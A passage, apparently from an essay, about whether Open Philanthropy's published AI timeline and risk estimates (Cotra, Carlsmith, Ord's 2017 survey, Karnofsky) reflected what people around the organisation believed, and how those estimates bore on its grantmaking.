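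Open Philanthropy's researchers also published more worrying views before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Carlsmith raised his estimate in May of that year, and Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in August. Open Philanthropy had also published Soares's review of Carlsmith's report, with its estimate of over 77%. Readers could therefore find more than the milder numbers. But Cotra's revision was a forum post, which Yudkowsky had said he wouldn't count, and publishing Soares's review didn't mean that Open Philanthropy endorsed it.

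The written evidence from Oxford, which Yudkowsky had singled out, goes against him on dates. Toby Ord, a philosopher there who helped found the effective altruism movement, ran an exercise in 2017 with well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, the research group that Bostrom led. Each person drew a curve showing how likely they thought AGI was by each year, without seeing the others' curves. Ord later went back to the curves and reported the eight medians: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, 17 years after the exercise.

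Ord himself put the existential risk from AI at 10% in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. That is at the upper limit of what Yudkowsky considered unreasonably low, so Yudkowsky's complaint about risk still partly holds. Eight people are also a small group, and they didn't control Open Philanthropy's money.

### What people remember

Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the organisation's views, and that MIRI should expect decisions about its funding to be based on roughly those views.

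A commenter who is evidently Shah agreed with much of this. He had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, and he linked to his own 2019 conversation with AI Impacts. He wrote that if he had to assign beliefs to the whole organisation around 2020, they would be a median timeline of about 30 years and a risk of about 10%. But he doubted that these beliefs much affected grants for technical research. Funders, he argued, nearly always prefer to act on the possibility that AI will come soon and be dangerous, because their money can make the most difference in that case.

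Another commenter, apparently the one Shah calls Buck, went further. He thought that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety had targeted cases with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, and that most people working on those grants had put the risk of an AI takeover higher than Carlsmith did. He said he had found Carlsmith's report silly at the time. He wrote as someone familiar with the staff but didn't say he had been one of them. He offered little that an outsider could check apart from Karnofsky's 2016 essay.

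The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, likewise remembered close advisers to Open Philanthropy in 2017 expecting AGI within 10 to 20 years. He thought people around the organisation generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. He added that he had been wrong about dates himself, but that people shouldn't assume everyone in Oxford shared his views.

If these memories are accurate, it is unclear why the shorter timelines didn't become the public position. One commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. They took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that saying so would attract others to AI without making them more careful. No one else in the discussion confirmed this account. If it is true, it supports both sides, because people near the organisation did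 hold the views Yudkowsky thought were missing, but the public mostly heard about longer timelines.

Davidson's takeoff report, which gave earlier dates for AI than Cotra had, came out only after ChatGPT's release, so a cynic might suspect that Open Philanthropy had held it back. Someone who worked on the report's engineering said it was essentially finished well before the release. Shah added that a large, badly run organisation could hardly have noticed the change in public opinion, reversed its policy and polished a long report in about two months.

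Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also took part in the discussion, thought that Yudkowsky had exaggerated but was broadly right about how other people's beliefs had differed from his. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about the reports, which he saw as "earnest attempts" to work out the truth and let others argue with the reasoning. Yudkowsky accepted that the researchers were earnest, but complained that they hadn't realised how hard it is to keep one's beliefs from drifting towards what funders and friends find acceptable.

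### Whether better forecasts would have meant better grants

By December 2025, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 at more than 50%. In his reply, he accepted that his 2021 dates might count as bad forecasts, depending on how foreseeable the change had been. In his defence, he said he could think of very few people, Kokotajlo among them, who had made equally specific predictions that now looked better.

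Matthew Barnett, who had earlier collected forecasts of AI, still considered 2050 a reasonable median date for what Cotra had been forecasting, which he pointed out was a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. His own median was 2045.

Karnofsky mainly argued that a funder can make good decisions with mediocre forecasts. A trader deciding whether to buy a stock needs to know whether the price is too low, not the exact probability of every future price. He wrote that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years left. He also thought that following the advice of people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse. Many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy work, and some wanted the organisation to fund almost anything that could plausibly use the money.

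This is a strong answer to the claim that a late median must have led to bad grants, but it doesn't address the effect on the people who applied for the money. Yudkowsky argued that researchers know who pays them, and that a funder who says AI is probably far off and probably survivable will get papers that reflect that view. Shah recalled that Open Philanthropy had worried about this. When he was working at the research centre it funded, he asked someone from Open Philanthropy about one of their beliefs, and they refused to answer because they didn't want grantees to adopt the funder's opinions. He found this frustrating. Withholding opinions in this way was also of limited use once Open Philanthropy had published several hundred pages explaining what its researchers thought.
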